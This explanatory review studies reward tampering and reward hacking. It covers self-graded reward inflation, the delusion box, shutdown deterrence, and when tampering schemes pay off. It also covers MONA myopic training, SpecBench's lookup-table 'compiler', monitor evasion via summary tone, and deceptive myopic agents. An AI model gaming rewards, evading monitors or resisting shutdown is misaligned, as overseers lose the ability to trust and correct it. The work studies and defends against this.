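The Honest and Selfgrade conditions used the same prompts, so a difference between them shows the effect of letting the grade set the reward. For summaries, accuracy was the ROUGE score, which measures word overlap with a reference text.

When Llama graded its own summaries for reward, its reward rose to about 0.95, while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. In the Control condition, both were about 0.20. Africa and Ting define grade inflation as the average grade minus average accuracy. For summaries, it was about 0.92 in the Selfgrade condition and 0.55 in the Honest condition. The model was therefore overconfident even without any incentive, and the incentive added about 0.37 (own calculation). For film reviews, inflation in the Selfgrade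 condition was only about 0.20. Mistral inflated its grades in arithmetic but still reached an accuracy of 0.75, so a model can tamper with its reward and still do its task.

Each update in this experiment used only the current round's reward, compared with a running average of earlier rewards, so the models had no later reward to discount. They in effect had a horizon of one round, and they still tampered. However, giving oneself a high grade is about the simplest form of tampering, and Africa and Ting caution that larger models might resist it or do it more subtly.

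Corruption can also emerge after accuracy has improved. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model earned reward when an evaluator gave favourable answers to questions about the model's solutions. In the self-evaluation experiment, accuracy rose at first. With much longer training, it fell sharply while the reward kept rising, because the model had learned to get a "yes" for wrong solutions. Including the correct answer in the evaluator's prompt for 1 per cent of the problems prevented the fall in accuracy.

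More elaborate tampering seems rarer. The review *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reports that language models trained on a series of increasingly exploitable tasks rewrote their own reward functions in less than 1 per cent of trials on new tasks. It notes that such training is artificial and may not reflect natural conditions.

### The delusion box

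An agent may also be unsure whether it can tamper. Ring and Orseau study this case in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, using a hypothetical device called the delusion box. Everything the agent observes, including its reward, passes through the box. At each step, the agent chooses an ordinary action and a program for the box, which can replace any observation with another. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, calls this setup a precise analogue of the original wireheading experiment of 1954, in which a rat pressed a bar to send current to the reward centre of its brain.

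A reinforcement learning agent will program the box to return a reward of 1 forever. Let P be the probability it assigns to having such a box, and r its expected reward per step if it has a box but doesn't use it. Trying to use the box is worth at least P. Not trying is worth at most P·r + (1−P), because the reward without a box cannot exceed 1. The agent will therefore use the box at the latest when P exceeds 1/(2−r), which is 67 per cent for r = 0.5 and 91 per cent for r = 0.9 (own calculation). This threshold is cautious because it is based on the worst case, in which an agent without a box loses all reward by trying to use one. Ring and Orseau use a window of constant length but state that their discussion also applies to more general discount functions.

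Discounting can make the box more attractive. Ring and Orseau also consider an agent that receives a single reward of 1 when its observations show that it has reached a goal, and each step of delay halves the reward's value. Suppose the agent needs ten steps to reach the goal honestly but only three to fake the observations with the box. It will fake them if it thinks the probability that it has a box is above 0.8 per cent. With γ = 0.95 instead of 0.5, the threshold rises to 70 per cent, because a patient agent gains less from saving seven steps (own calculation).

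*AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) simulated an agent searching a maze for a source of reward. One tile in the maze let the agent replace all its rewards with a number of about 10¹⁶. The agent planned six steps ahead and searched normally until the tile came within that range. It then went straight to the tile and lost interest in the search. The short planning range delayed the tampering but did not prevent it, because ordinary exploration brought the agent close enough to the tile.

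### What corruption can cost

Reaching a source of corrupt reward takes time, during which the agent may earn less. In a simulation by Everitt and colleagues, an agent moved around a small grid. Goal tiles gave a reward of 0.9, empty tiles 0.1, and one corrupt tile gave an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. The agent used Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, with γ = 0.9 and took a random action one time in ten. With one goal tile, it averaged an observed reward of 0.92 per step and a true reward of less than 0.01 over a million steps.

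The discount function should affect whether the agent goes to the corrupt tile. If an agent on a goal tile knew all the rewards, it would walk at most two steps to reach the corrupt tile, or up to twelve at γ = 0.99 (own calculation). The agent in the simulation probably came close enough through its random moves. Once it is on the corrupt tile, it has no reason to leave under any discount function. Tampering schemes that take work to set up also require the agent to give up early reward, as the walk does.

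A designer can also penalize tampering directly. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) trained agents to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The agents were rewarded for reaching the goal and for reducing three simulated needs that grew over time. Because the second reward always equaled the reduction in need, its total could not exceed the starting level of need, 0.75, for any γ up to 1. Some agents could also take an action that reset their needs to zero. The best policy for these agents uses the reset once or twice and still reaches the goal. Yet agents solved the task in only 2 of 80 training runs with the reset action, compared with 71 of 80 without it.

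Most agents with the reset action never learned the task, and their behaviour remained close to random. Giving up on the task was a mistake even by the agents' own discounted reward, so the discount function does not explain this failure. With a penalty of 0.1 per reset, the agents solved the task in every run, but with a penalty of 0.01 they solved it in only 3 of 20. A calculation based on the best policy can therefore underestimate how much a real learner will tamper.

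Çağatan and Zhao (2026) report a related problem in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, where they trained language models on simple grid tasks in which observed and true reward differ. Training raised observed reward but did not improve true reward and sometimes lowered it, because the models settled on a strategy with high observed reward before they had found a safer one.

Tampering may also lead to discovery and shutdown. Suppose that a tampering agent receives 1 per step, but at each step there is a 5 per cent chance that an operator notices and shuts it down for good. After that, its reward is 0. Its discounted average reward is then

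(1−γ)/(1−0.95γ),

and it will tamper if its honest reward r is lower than this. The threshold is 0.95 at γ = 0.5, 0.51 at γ = 0.95 and 0.17 at γ = 0.99. For a quadratic discounter aged 1,000, it is about 0.02 (own calculation). The threat of shutdown therefore works much better on patient agents, but it works only if the operator can detect tampering and the agent cannot prevent the shutdown.

At γ = 0.95, an agent's future rewards are worth 10 if it earns 0.5 per step and 20 if it has secured 1 per step (own calculation), so it has a strong reason to try. Ring and Orseau also let the environment read and rewrite the agent's code. In their example, an agent with a delusion box receives a reward of 1 as long as its code stays intact. If the environment rewrites the code, a simple program takes over and the reward is always 0. The agent's best policy is therefore the same as that of an agent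 whose only aim is to survive.

### Death as a reward of zero

The shutdown calculation assumed that death has a reward of 0. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) derives this value for AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent that considers every environment a computer program could simulate. Some of these programs stop producing observations, and no general method can identify them all in advance. As a result, the probabilities that AIXI assigns to possible next observations can add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies. They prove that it has the same effect on the agent's values as a chance of entering an inescapable state where the reward is always 0. This holds for any discount weights with a finite sum.

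Death always has a reward of 0. If all other rewards lie between 0 and 1, death is the worst possible outcome, and an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death whenever it has an alternative of positive value. If the designer subtracts 1 from every other reward, so that they lie between −1 and 0, death becomes the best possible outcome, and the agent will seek it if those rewards are strictly negative. Shifting all rewards by the same amount normally doesn't change what an agent does, but this shift leaves the reward for death at 0.

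When rewards range from −1 to 0, a tampering agent gives itself the maximum of 0 at every step, which is also what it would get after shutdown. Shutdown therefore does not lower its total reward, so no discount function can make the threat of shutdown effective (own calculation).

Like Sozou's agent, AIXI lowers its estimate of the risk of death as it survives. Martin and colleagues prove that its estimate for the path it follows tends to zero, even if the true risk stays the same. For example, suppose an agent is initially 90 per cent sure that tampering carries a 5 per cent risk of shutdown per step, and assigns the other 10 per cent to tampering being safe. If it tampers and survives for 100 steps, it will be only 5 per cent sure that the risk exists (own calculation). An agent that never tampers does not get this evidence and may keep its high estimate of the risk indefinitely.

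Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, question whether missing probability should count as death. A program that stops making predictions may just be a poor model of the world, and they know of no strong argument that this missing probability matches a real chance of dying. They propose treating it as complete ignorance about what happens next. Their method, the Choquet integral, in effect assumes the worst future that the possible rewards allow.

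If the lowest possible reward is 0, interpreting missing probability as death or as ignorance gives the same values, because the worst future is a reward of 0 forever. Otherwise, the two interpretations can lead to different choices. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, a safe action gives a reward of 1. A risky action gives 2, but half the time the environment ends before the reward arrives. The discount weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Under the death interpretation, always choosing the risky action is worth 2/3 and always choosing the safe one is worth 1, so the agent prefers the safe policy. Under the ignorance interpretation, the worst possible future still gives a reward of 1 per step, so the risky policy is worth 4/3 and the agent prefers it (own calculation).

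The interpretation also matters when rewards range from −1 to 0. An agent that interprets missing probability as death would welcome it, whereas one that interprets it as ignorance would try to avoid it, expecting −1 at every later step (own calculation). Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that ignorance doesn't by itself justify such pessimism. To make shutdown a reliable deterrent, a designer would have to include it explicitly in the agent's model of the environment, with a lower reward than the agent can earn honestly.

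## Corruption that pays later: why patience raises the risk

Tampering can take a long time to prepare. An agent may have to gain access to a server, learn how its reward software works or win an operator's trust. Whether this preparation is worthwhile depends on how much weight the agent gives to the rewards that follow.

### The price of a scheme

Suppose a scheme takes n steps to set up, during which the agent receives nothing, and then pays 1 at every later step. Honest work pays r at every step. After dividing by the total discount weight, honest work is worth r. The scheme is worth the tail weight at n steps, because it pays the maximum on that share of the weight and nothing on the rest. An agent that must decide once and for all therefore takes the scheme exactly when

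Γ(k+n)/Γ(k) > r.

For geometric discounting, this condition is γⁿ > r, or n < ln(1/r)/ln(1/γ). For quadratic discounting, it is n < k·(1/r − 1). The table gives the setup time, in steps, at which the agent is indifferent (own calculation).

| Discount function | r = 0.9 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric, γ = 0.9 | 1 | 7 | 22 |
| Geometric, γ = 0.99 | 10 | 69 | 229 |
| Geometric, γ = 0.999 | 105 | 693 | 2,301 |
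| Quadratic, age 100 | 11 | 100 | 900 |
| Quadratic, age 1,000 | 111 | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Quadratic, age 10,000 | 1,111 | 10,000 | 90,000 |

At r = 0.5, the limit is the effective horizon. A scheme that is too slow for a geometric agent today will therefore always be too slow, but any scheme with a finite delay will eventually be fast enough for a quadratic agent. Rewarding honest work more lowers the limit for both agents. Raising r from 0.5 to 0.9 cuts it to about a seventh for geometric discounting and a ninth for quadratic discounting.

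An agent that keeps earning some reward while it prepares the scheme will accept a much longer setup. If honest work yields 0.5 per step and the agent still earns 0.4 per step during the setup, the limit at γ = 0.99 rises from 69 steps to 178. A risk of failure shortens the limit. If the scheme works only half the time and the agent otherwise returns to honest work, the limit falls from 69 steps to 40. If failure instead means permanent shutdown with a reward of 0, the agent never takes the scheme, because even an instant setup would only match the 0.5 from honest work (own calculation).

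Agents can usually choose when to start. A geometric agent gains nothing from this choice, because any scheme worth taking is worth starting immediately. A quadratic agent may do better by waiting. With r = 0.5 and a setup of 1,000 steps, it would accept a now-or-never offer at any age above 1,000 steps, but if it can choose when to start, it works honestly until it is about 2,414 steps old and then begins (own calculation). It plans this from the start and, because it is time consistent, carries the plan out. An operator can therefore infer little from 2,000 steps of good behaviour about what a power discounter will do later.

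A naive hyperbolic agent may put off tampering just as it puts off other work. With κ = 0.1, β = 2, r = 0.5 and a setup of five steps, starting now is better than never starting, but the best plan is to work for three more steps first. The agent makes the same plan at every step, so it never starts. A sophisticated agent with the same weights foresees this and starts after at most six steps (own calculation). Procrastination is therefore poor protection, since it disappears once the agent learns to predict its own future choices.

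### What a short horizon costs

Making the agent impatient leads it to turn down slow corruption schemes, but also honest projects with the same timing. With γ = 0.9 and an honest reward of 0.5, for example, it will turn down every scheme that takes seven or more steps of work without reward.

Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, calculate how much this can cost. They consider an agent that maximises reward perfectly but uses a discount factor γ below the correct one, γ*. They measure the loss by the correct factor. When γ is close to 1, the largest possible loss is about

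(2·γ*ʰ − 1)/(1 − γ*),

where h is the agent's effective horizon. (The printed approximation lacks a minus sign in the exponent.)

The worst case is an investment that the agent wrongly refuses. Suppose the investment gives no reward for h steps and 1 per step afterwards, while a quick alternative gives 1 per step for h steps and nothing afterwards. The impatient agent is indifferent between them, so it may take the quick reward. Under the correct discount factor γ*, the investment is worth γ*ʰ/(1−γ*) and the quick reward is worth (1−γ*ʰ)/(1−γ*). The formula above is the difference between these values. If the correct factor is 0.999, an agent with γ = 0.998 can lose 41 per cent of the highest achievable value, one with γ = 0.99 can lose 87 per cent, and one with γ = 0.9 can lose about 99 per cent (own calculation). These are worst cases, and an agent whose tasks all give their rewards quickly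 would lose nothing.

The bound stays the same as the agent ages, even if the agent can rewrite its own code, as long as it optimises perfectly. For agents that make mistakes, Tětek and colleagues find a further drawback of impatience. If an agent's choices may fall short of the best discounted value by up to ε, it may make a change to its own code that ruins its behaviour t steps later. Discounting multiplies the later damage by γᵗ, so the change lowers today's value very little and can stay within the margin of error. In the worst case, the loss measured at the later time grows like ε/γᵗ until all value is lost. If ε is a thousandth of the maximum value, this takes about 687 steps at γ = 0.99 but only 66 at γ = 0.9 (own calculation). The result assumes that the agent can modify itself without restriction and that nobody corrects it.

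A long-standing objection to planning cut-offs is that they make an agent indifferent to disasters just beyond them. An agent that plans 1,000 years ahead would accept a catastrophe in year 1,001 in return for a tiny gain now. If its planning window moves forward, the agent starts to take the catastrophe into account a year later, when it may be too late to prevent it. Geometric discounting has no cut-off, but with a factor of 0.95 per year, harm to one person today still outweighs the same harm to 168 people a century from now (own calculation). A horizon short enough to rule out slow tampering therefore also gives the agent little reason to avoid harm that develops slowly.

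### Foresight from an overseer

A designer might keep the short horizon and get the foresight from somewhere else. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a training method of this kind, called myopic optimization with non-myopic approval.

The method targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high reward through an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps. Developers usually deal with reward hacking by noticing it and changing the reward, but this fails if no overseer understands the strategy.

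Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to pick the action with the highest

reward now + γ·(expected value of what follows).

The part after the plus sign is what makes preparation attractive, because it credits an early step with the rewards that the step makes possible later. MONA drops this part, which amounts to setting γ = 0. It adds an approval reward instead, in which an overseer estimates how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The agent then maximises

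reward now + approval.

During training, an overseer scores each of the agent's actions without waiting for its consequences. The overseer can be a person, a fixed rule or a model of human judgments, and can take as long as it needs to score an action. The training algorithm makes the action more or less likely based only on its immediate reward and the overseer's score. A reward that arrives at a later step affects only the agent's behaviour at that step.

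In the setup example, a preparatory step earns 0 plus its approval, and an honest step earns r plus its approval. The agent prefers the preparatory step only if the overseer's approval of it exceeds that of the honest step by more than r, no matter how much reward the scheme would eventually bring (own calculation). The overseer doesn't need to recognise the scheme, because an overseer who sees no reason for a step will tend to score it below ordinary work. In the interview *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, Filan describes tampering as an investment, and Lindner, who worked on the method, replies that the early steps of such an investment usually look odd.

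Farquhar and colleagues prove a matching result about incentives. An ordinary agent can gain by controlling any later state or reward, while a MONA agent can gain only by controlling its action's immediate result, reward and approval. The MONA agent still has a reason to mislead the overseer about its present action, but no reason to act now to make it easier to mislead the overseer later.

Good approval can make such an agent quite capable. Suppose the approval equals the reward that an expert could expect to collect after the agent's action. The agent then picks the action that would be best if the expert finished the task, and Farquhar and colleagues prove that it earns at least as much reward as the expert from every state. If the approval comes from an optimal policy, the agent is optimal too. These results are reassuring only if the reward is correct. When the observed reward is corrupt,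 the optimal policy includes tampering, so approval based on perfect foresight about observed reward would lead the agent to tamper again.

### Three test environments

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments, giving both methods the same rewards.

In the first, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another copy of the model graded whether the tests were valid and correct, but was not instructed to check how much of the problem they covered. The reward for the code was the share of the model's own tests that it passed, minus a small penalty for length. This reward counted ten times as much as the reward for the tests. The model was already good at such problems, so the prompt told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement.

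Across ten training runs, ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to write correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all had the same answer. Its code passed these tests easily but did badly on a separate set of good tests. The MONA models earned less observed reward but did better on the separate tests.

Filan questions why MONA works here. If the grader scores only correctness, trivial tests do as well as thorough ones, so a myopic agent has no reason to avoid the trivial ones. Lindner agrees that this could happen in principle, but thinks the grader slightly preferred more thorough tests, as a human overseer probably would. Both conditions used the same grader, so the comparison still shows that the longer horizon caused the hacking. But MONA's good result depended on the grader judging tests better than its instructions required.

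The second environment used synthetic loan applications. The model first summarised an application, and a monitor penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality. The model then used the summary to accept or reject the application. The researchers built the data so that the correct decision always matched the applicant's nationality but matched the sign of the applicant's cash flow only 70 per cent of the time, so decisions based on nationality earned a high reward.

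In five runs, ordinary reinforcement learning produced models that scored higher than is possible without knowing the applicant's nationality. The monitor rarely penalized them, with average penalties below 0.002 out of 1. When the researchers changed only the nationality in an application, the models' performance dropped sharply, which shows that nationality affected the decisions. In one example, the summary described the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. MONA models reached about the best score possible without nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect them.

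The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid in which an agent pushes boxes into a hole. The agent gains 1 for each box it delivers and loses 0.01 for each step that doesn't deliver one. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. The designers want the agent to deliver one box, but it can push a box in front of the camera and then deliver both. In the version with a 50-step limit, the extra moves reduce the reward by at most 0.5 and the second box adds 1, so an agent that doesn't discount should always block the camera if it has time (own calculation).

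This environment comes closest to testing the discount function itself, because the researchers could change the agent's horizon alone. They used the value of following a policy that delivers one box as the approval. The agent delivered one box when its horizon was one step, but blocked the camera when its horizon was long enough. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all. Even with a lot of noise, it did the task well without hacking over a range of horizons.

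An agent that looks M steps ahead lies between MONA and ordinary training, and its window moves forward as a constant-horizon agent's does. Farquhar and colleagues warn that such an agent can still carry out some schemes longer than M steps. If the early steps happen to bring high reward for other reasons, the agent can take them by accident and later find the scheme's final reward within its window. Farquhar and colleagues also show that a longer window can reduce total reward, using a three-step problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead gets 91 and one that looks two steps ahead gets −91.

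### What MONA leaves open

The approval must not depend on what happens after the action. In the loan environment, Farquhar and colleagues scored each summary by having a fixed copy of the model make the loan decision and checking whether that decision was correct. The agent soon learned to hint at nationality through the tone of the summary, and the fixed copy picked up the hint. The agent still had γ = 0, but its approval now included a later reward. In the extreme case, the overseer waits for the whole outcome and uses it as the approval, which is ordinary reinforcement learning. An agent's effective patience therefore depends on how its approval is computed as well as on its discount factor.

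Filan describes a case in which an overseer approves a step because they foresee that it will lead to high reward but don't foresee the bad way of getting it. An overseer who didn't foresee the reward, or who foresaw both, would give the step no special approval. Lindner considers this partial foresight unlikely for a person imagining the future, but more likely for a prediction market, where some traders may spot the exploit and bet on its success without telling anyone.

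MONA also does not prevent corruption within a single step. In the programming environment, the model sometimes wrote code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. The penalty for long code, not MONA, discouraged this. A step should therefore be small enough for the overseer to judge. Lindner advises choosing the longest step in which the agent can neither cause catastrophic harm nor set up a plan that people cannot undo. This advice is hard to apply when the agent's abilities are unknown, because a more capable agent can do more in one step.

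The agent's performance is limited by what the overseer can appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues cite move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts at first took the move for a mistake, so an overseer would probably not have approved of it. Filan thinks the example overstates the problem, because strong players found the move strange but did not dismiss it. Many surprising computer moves, he says, make sense to a person who looks about ten moves ahead. He suggests training a Go program with approval from an amateur-level player to see how far it could surpass its overseer. Lindner is hopeful for a similar reason. He often recognises a good research proposal that he would not have thought of himself.

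Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because developers could still detect and fix most reward hacking. That advice soon became outdated. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, reports that OpenAI models spent more than two months exploiting an internal software system during training. They first used it to exchange messages and later gained administrator control. OpenAI noticed only when the system crashed in early July 2026. Days after OpenAI fixed the flaws, the models found another way to communicate and then attacked the AI company Hugging Face, apparently to cheat on tests. This was a multi-step scheme that the overseers did not see, though nobody has shown that a long training horizon caused it.

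The main follow-up experiment so far, *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), is small. It started from the published results for neural-network agents. With ordinary training, the agent blocked the camera in 91.5 per cent of episodes and behaved as intended in 7.7 per cent. With MONA and perfect approval, it never blocked the camera and behaved as intended in 99.9 per cent.

Heath then replaced the perfect approval with a learned one. This was one classifier's estimate of the probability that an action belonged to intended behaviour, minus another's estimate of the probability that it belonged to hacking. In the best run, the agent again never blocked the camera, but it completed the task in only 11.9 per cent of episodes. Heath's runs lasted between 768 and 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most settings had a single run. An agent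 that fails at nearly everything has little chance to hack, as Heath points out, so the absence of camera blocking is weak evidence of safety. The experiment does show that MONA's good results with perfect approval do not automatically carry over to learned approval.

### Short-sighted agents that act far-sighted

MONA controls which behavior training rewards, but the resulting agent may still care about the future for other reasons. The post *Open Problems with Myopia* collects several ways this could happen, using the example of an agent that can press a button to get +1 reward in this episode and −10 in the next. An agent with γ = 0 should press it. An agent that leaves the button alone gives up reward now for more reward later. The post treats this as a simple model of deception, where an AI system behaves well in training to get its way afterwards.

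An agent may leave the button alone because it reasons that its earlier selves think exactly as it does. If it presses, they probably pressed too, and it receives 1 − 10 = −9. If it doesn't, they probably didn't either, and it receives 0. By this reasoning, refraining is better by 9 within the present episode, so the agent would refrain even if it gave the future zero weight.

Uncertainty about the date can have the same effect. Suppose any agent that presses the button after step 1,000 receives a penalty of 10. An agent that doesn't know the current step will not press the button if it thinks there is more than a 10 per cent chance that step 1,000 has passed. Similarly, a system that can't tell whether it is in training or in use may behave deceptively in case it is in use.

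In a third example, one button ends the environment and gives the agent a reward of +1, while another gives the agent -1 and the previous episode's agent +10. The agent might press the second button, reasoning that its predecessor may have simulated it to decide whether it should exist.

These three arguments apply only to agents with particular views about how to make decisions. The post suggests building agents that ignore the arguments, so that they always defect against copies of themselves and never doubt who or when they are. It concedes that such an agent might rewrite itself, since agents that cooperate with their copies often do better. A commenter argues that standard training algorithms reward agents for defecting in such situations if the training includes them, which makes collusion between successive selves less likely. The commenter is less confident about agents that are unsure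 of their situation.

A more basic problem is that short-sightedness doesn't determine what an agent wants. For example, an agent could have the short-sighted goal of never pressing the button. Any sequence of actions satisfies some short-sighted goal, so knowing that an agent is short-sighted is never enough to call it safe. According to the post, harmful goals of this kind are unlikely to arise in practice.

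It also distinguishes myopic training from myopic thinking. Setting γ = 0 determines which actions the algorithm reinforces, but Farquhar and colleagues accept that a trained network can still contain longer-range plans. If developers give a model a stable character by other means, it may pursue long schemes that its training never rewarded. The setup-cost calculation therefore describes an agent that maximises reward using the discount function its designer chose. For other agents, it describes only the pressure from training.

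### Longer tasks and larger gaps

Coding agents now work on projects that take many hours, and evidence suggests that reward hacking gets worse as projects grow. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 30 programming tasks, from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agents could see and run tests that checked each feature separately. Hidden tests then checked whether the features worked together, as the written specification required. The researchers call the difference between the two pass rates the reward hacking gap.

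All the models passed nearly all the visible tests. The gap varied far more, and its 90th percentile rose by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the size of the reference solution. The largest gap was 21 points for tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points for tasks over 25,000 lines. Size explained only about a fifth of the variation, so it is a poor predictor of the gap on any single task.

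In the most extreme case described, an agent had to write a C compiler. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" looked up each program and returned the stored answer, passing 97 per cent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53 per cent of the visible tests and 43 per cent of the hidden ones. The search procedure around the agent discarded the real compiler because it scored lower on the visible tests.

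Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, an agent wrote separate code for each feature, and the pieces did not work together. One database program passed all the visible tests but only 35 per cent of the hidden ones. The gap between visible and hidden test results therefore includes ordinary bad engineering as well as cheating.

These results are not evidence about discounting. The number of lines measures the size of the finished program, not the agent's discount horizon, which is how long it will wait for a reward. The lookup table raised the visible score as soon as the agent ran the tests, so even an agent with no patience would have had reason to write it. The study also did not vary the agents' discount functions or report what discounting their developers used in training.

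Zhao and colleagues offer a different explanation, that the number of possible interactions between features grows faster than the number of tests. Their figures support it. The short tasks had one visible test for about every 96 lines of reference code, and the long tasks had one for about every 840 (own calculation). Adding tests, the remedy this explanation suggests, had mixed effects. When the agents could also see tests that combined features, the gap on the database task fell from 35 points to 9, but the gap on the compiler task grew by 25 points.

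The study also doesn't settle how reward hacking will change as models improve. Stronger models had smaller gaps in SpecBench, but Rogero cites two other investigations in which stronger models generally cheated more, with one model family as an exception in each.

To isolate the effect of patience, an experiment has to keep the task fixed and change only the horizon. Camera Dropbox does this, so it is better evidence about discounting than SpecBench, though its tiny grid makes it much weaker evidence about the coding agents people use.

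## Corruption that pays now and costs later: addiction

Slow tampering schemes tempt patient agents, but corruption that raises reward immediately and lowers it later tempts impatient ones. Suppose an agent can set its own reward to the maximum of 1, but an audit ten steps later will expose the change, and an operator will then shut the agent down for good. The agent receives 1 for ten steps and 0 at every later step.

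### The price of a temporary high

Let a source of reward yield 1 per step for K steps and then 0 forever, while honest work yields r at every step. Honest work is again worth r after dividing by the total discount weight, while the high is worth the share of the weight that falls on the first K steps, or 1 minus the tail weight. An agent that must decide once and for all therefore refuses the high when

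Γ(k+K)/Γ(k) ≥ 1 − r.

For geometric discounting, this condition is γᴷ ≥ 1 − r. With r = 1/2 and K = 10, the agent refuses the high only if γ is at least 0.933. At γ = 0.9, the high is worth 0.65 and the agent takes it. At γ = 0.95, it is worth 0.40 and the agent keeps working. The table gives the lowest γ at which an agent refuses (own calculation).

| Length of the high, K | r = 0.9 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.1 |
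|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 10 steps | 0.794 | 0.933 | 0.990 |
| 100 steps | 0.977 | 0.993 | 0.9989 |
| 1,000 steps | 0.9977 | 0.9993 | 0.9999 |

For every γ below 1, a long enough high will tempt the agent. Raising the reward for honest work, r, makes the agent refuse longer highs. At γ = 0.95, raising r from 0.5 to 0.9 extends the longest high it refuses from 13 steps to 44.

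The threshold also depends on how long the bad period lasts. Suppose r is 0.5 and the agent returns to honest work after a bad period at 0. If the high and the bad period both last 10 steps, every geometric agent takes the high, because it gains half a point per step first and loses the same amount per step later, when losses are discounted more. If the bad period lasts 20 steps, only agents with γ above 0.953 refuse (own calculation).

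A quadratic discounter is most at risk when it is young. At age k, its tail weight after a K-step high is k/(k+K), so at r = 0.5 it refuses any high that is no longer than its age. If a ten-step high is always available, the agent takes it immediately if it is younger than ten steps and never takes it otherwise. By contrast, an agent with a fixed lifetime works honestly until ten steps remain and then takes the high, because the bad period would begin only after its last step (own calculation).

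A hyperbolic agent may reverse its plan. With κ = 0.1, β = 2 and r = 0.5, it plans to refuse a 20-step high that is more than ten steps away, but takes the same high when it arrives (own calculation).

### A dose with a delayed cost

A single dose shows this reversal more simply. Suppose a dose adds 1 to the agent's reward now and subtracts 3 four steps later. (To keep rewards between 0 and 1, one can divide both numbers by four and give the agent a normal reward of 0.75.) With weights of 1/(1+delay), a dose that is s steps away is worth

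1/(1+s) − 3/(5+s).

| Steps until the dose | Value of the benefit | Value of the cost | Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.20 | abstain |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.43 | abstain |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | indifferent |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.60 | take it |

The agent plans to abstain as long as the dose is more than one step away, but takes it when it arrives. If a dose is available at every step, the agent takes every one. From the fifth step onwards, it gains 1 from the new dose and loses 3 from an old one at each step, a net loss of 2, while always planning to stop soon (own calculation).

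Predicting its own behaviour does not help this agent. The effects of the doses simply add up, so whether later selves take theirs does not affect today's choice. A sophisticated agent therefore takes every dose too, although it would precommit if it could. Ten steps ahead, it would give up as much as 0.11 to make the dose unavailable (own calculation).

A geometric agent values the same dose at γˢ·(1 − 3γ⁴). The distance s affects the size of this value but not its sign, so the agent takes the dose at every distance if γ is below 0.76 and at none if γ is above it. A quadratic agent takes doses that arrive before age 5, is indifferent at age 5 and refuses them afterwards. It plans these choices in advance (own calculation).

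An observer who sees an agent take one dose therefore cannot tell whether it is breaking a plan or carrying one out. Theories of human addiction also differ on whether people who take a drug are breaking their plans or carrying them out.

### Addiction as a consistent plan

Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, describe an addict who discounts geometrically, foresees the consequences of each choice and never departs from the plan. Past use of the addictive good builds up a stock, which wears off at a rate δ. A harmful good is one whose stock lowers later well-being or earnings. A person is potentially addicted if using more today leads them to use more in future. Near a steady level of use, this happens when

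(σ + 2δ)·a > h.

Here *σ* is the discount rate, *a* measures how much a larger stock raises the benefit of using a little more now, and *h* measures how quickly the harm of adding to the stock grows with the stock.

Impatience makes the condition easier to meet. With δ = 0.5, h = 0.3 and a = 0.25, the good is addictive for someone with σ = 0.5 but not for someone who does not discount. With a = 0.4, it is addictive even at σ = 0 (own calculation). Becker and Murphy conclude that present-oriented people are more prone to harmful addictions, but that discounting is not necessary for addiction. They also note that old people who do not discount may act as if they did, because they have few years left to suffer the later harm. The agent with a fixed lifetime behaves the same way.

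The theory accounts for some familiar features of addiction. When a is large, moderate use is unstable. Someone just below a critical stock drifts towards abstinence, while someone just above it uses more and more. A temporary shock can push a person past that level, and Becker and Murphy give the example of soldiers who began using drugs under the stress of the Vietnam War and continued at home. The theory also implies that strong addictions end abruptly if they end at all.

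Becker and Murphy argue that addicts look ahead, and cite as evidence the fall in American smoking after the Surgeon General's 1964 report linked smoking to disease. One study estimated that cigarette consumption per person after eleven years was 34 per cent lower than it would otherwise have been. Smokers who ignored the future would not have responded to a warning about illness decades away.

Critics object that real addicts are often miserable. Becker and Murphy reply that people often become addicted because something has made them unhappy, and that they would be even unhappier without the drug. This reply explains the misery but not why so many addicts try to stop and fail.

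Greater patience would end only some of the addictions in this model. With a = 0.25, a person whose σ fell from 0.5 to 0 would no longer meet the condition for addiction, but with a = 0.4 no reduction in σ is enough. The person also has no reason to want to become more patient, since they already have the plan they prefer.

### Addiction as a broken plan

Gruber and Köszegi, in *Is Addiction “Rational”?* (2001), keep most of this model but replace the geometric discounting. Their smokers give weight 1 to the present and weights bγ, bγ², bγ³ and so on to later periods, with b below 1. (They write β for b and δ for γ.) The factor b reduces the weight of every future period by the same proportion, so comparisons between two future dates depend only on γ.

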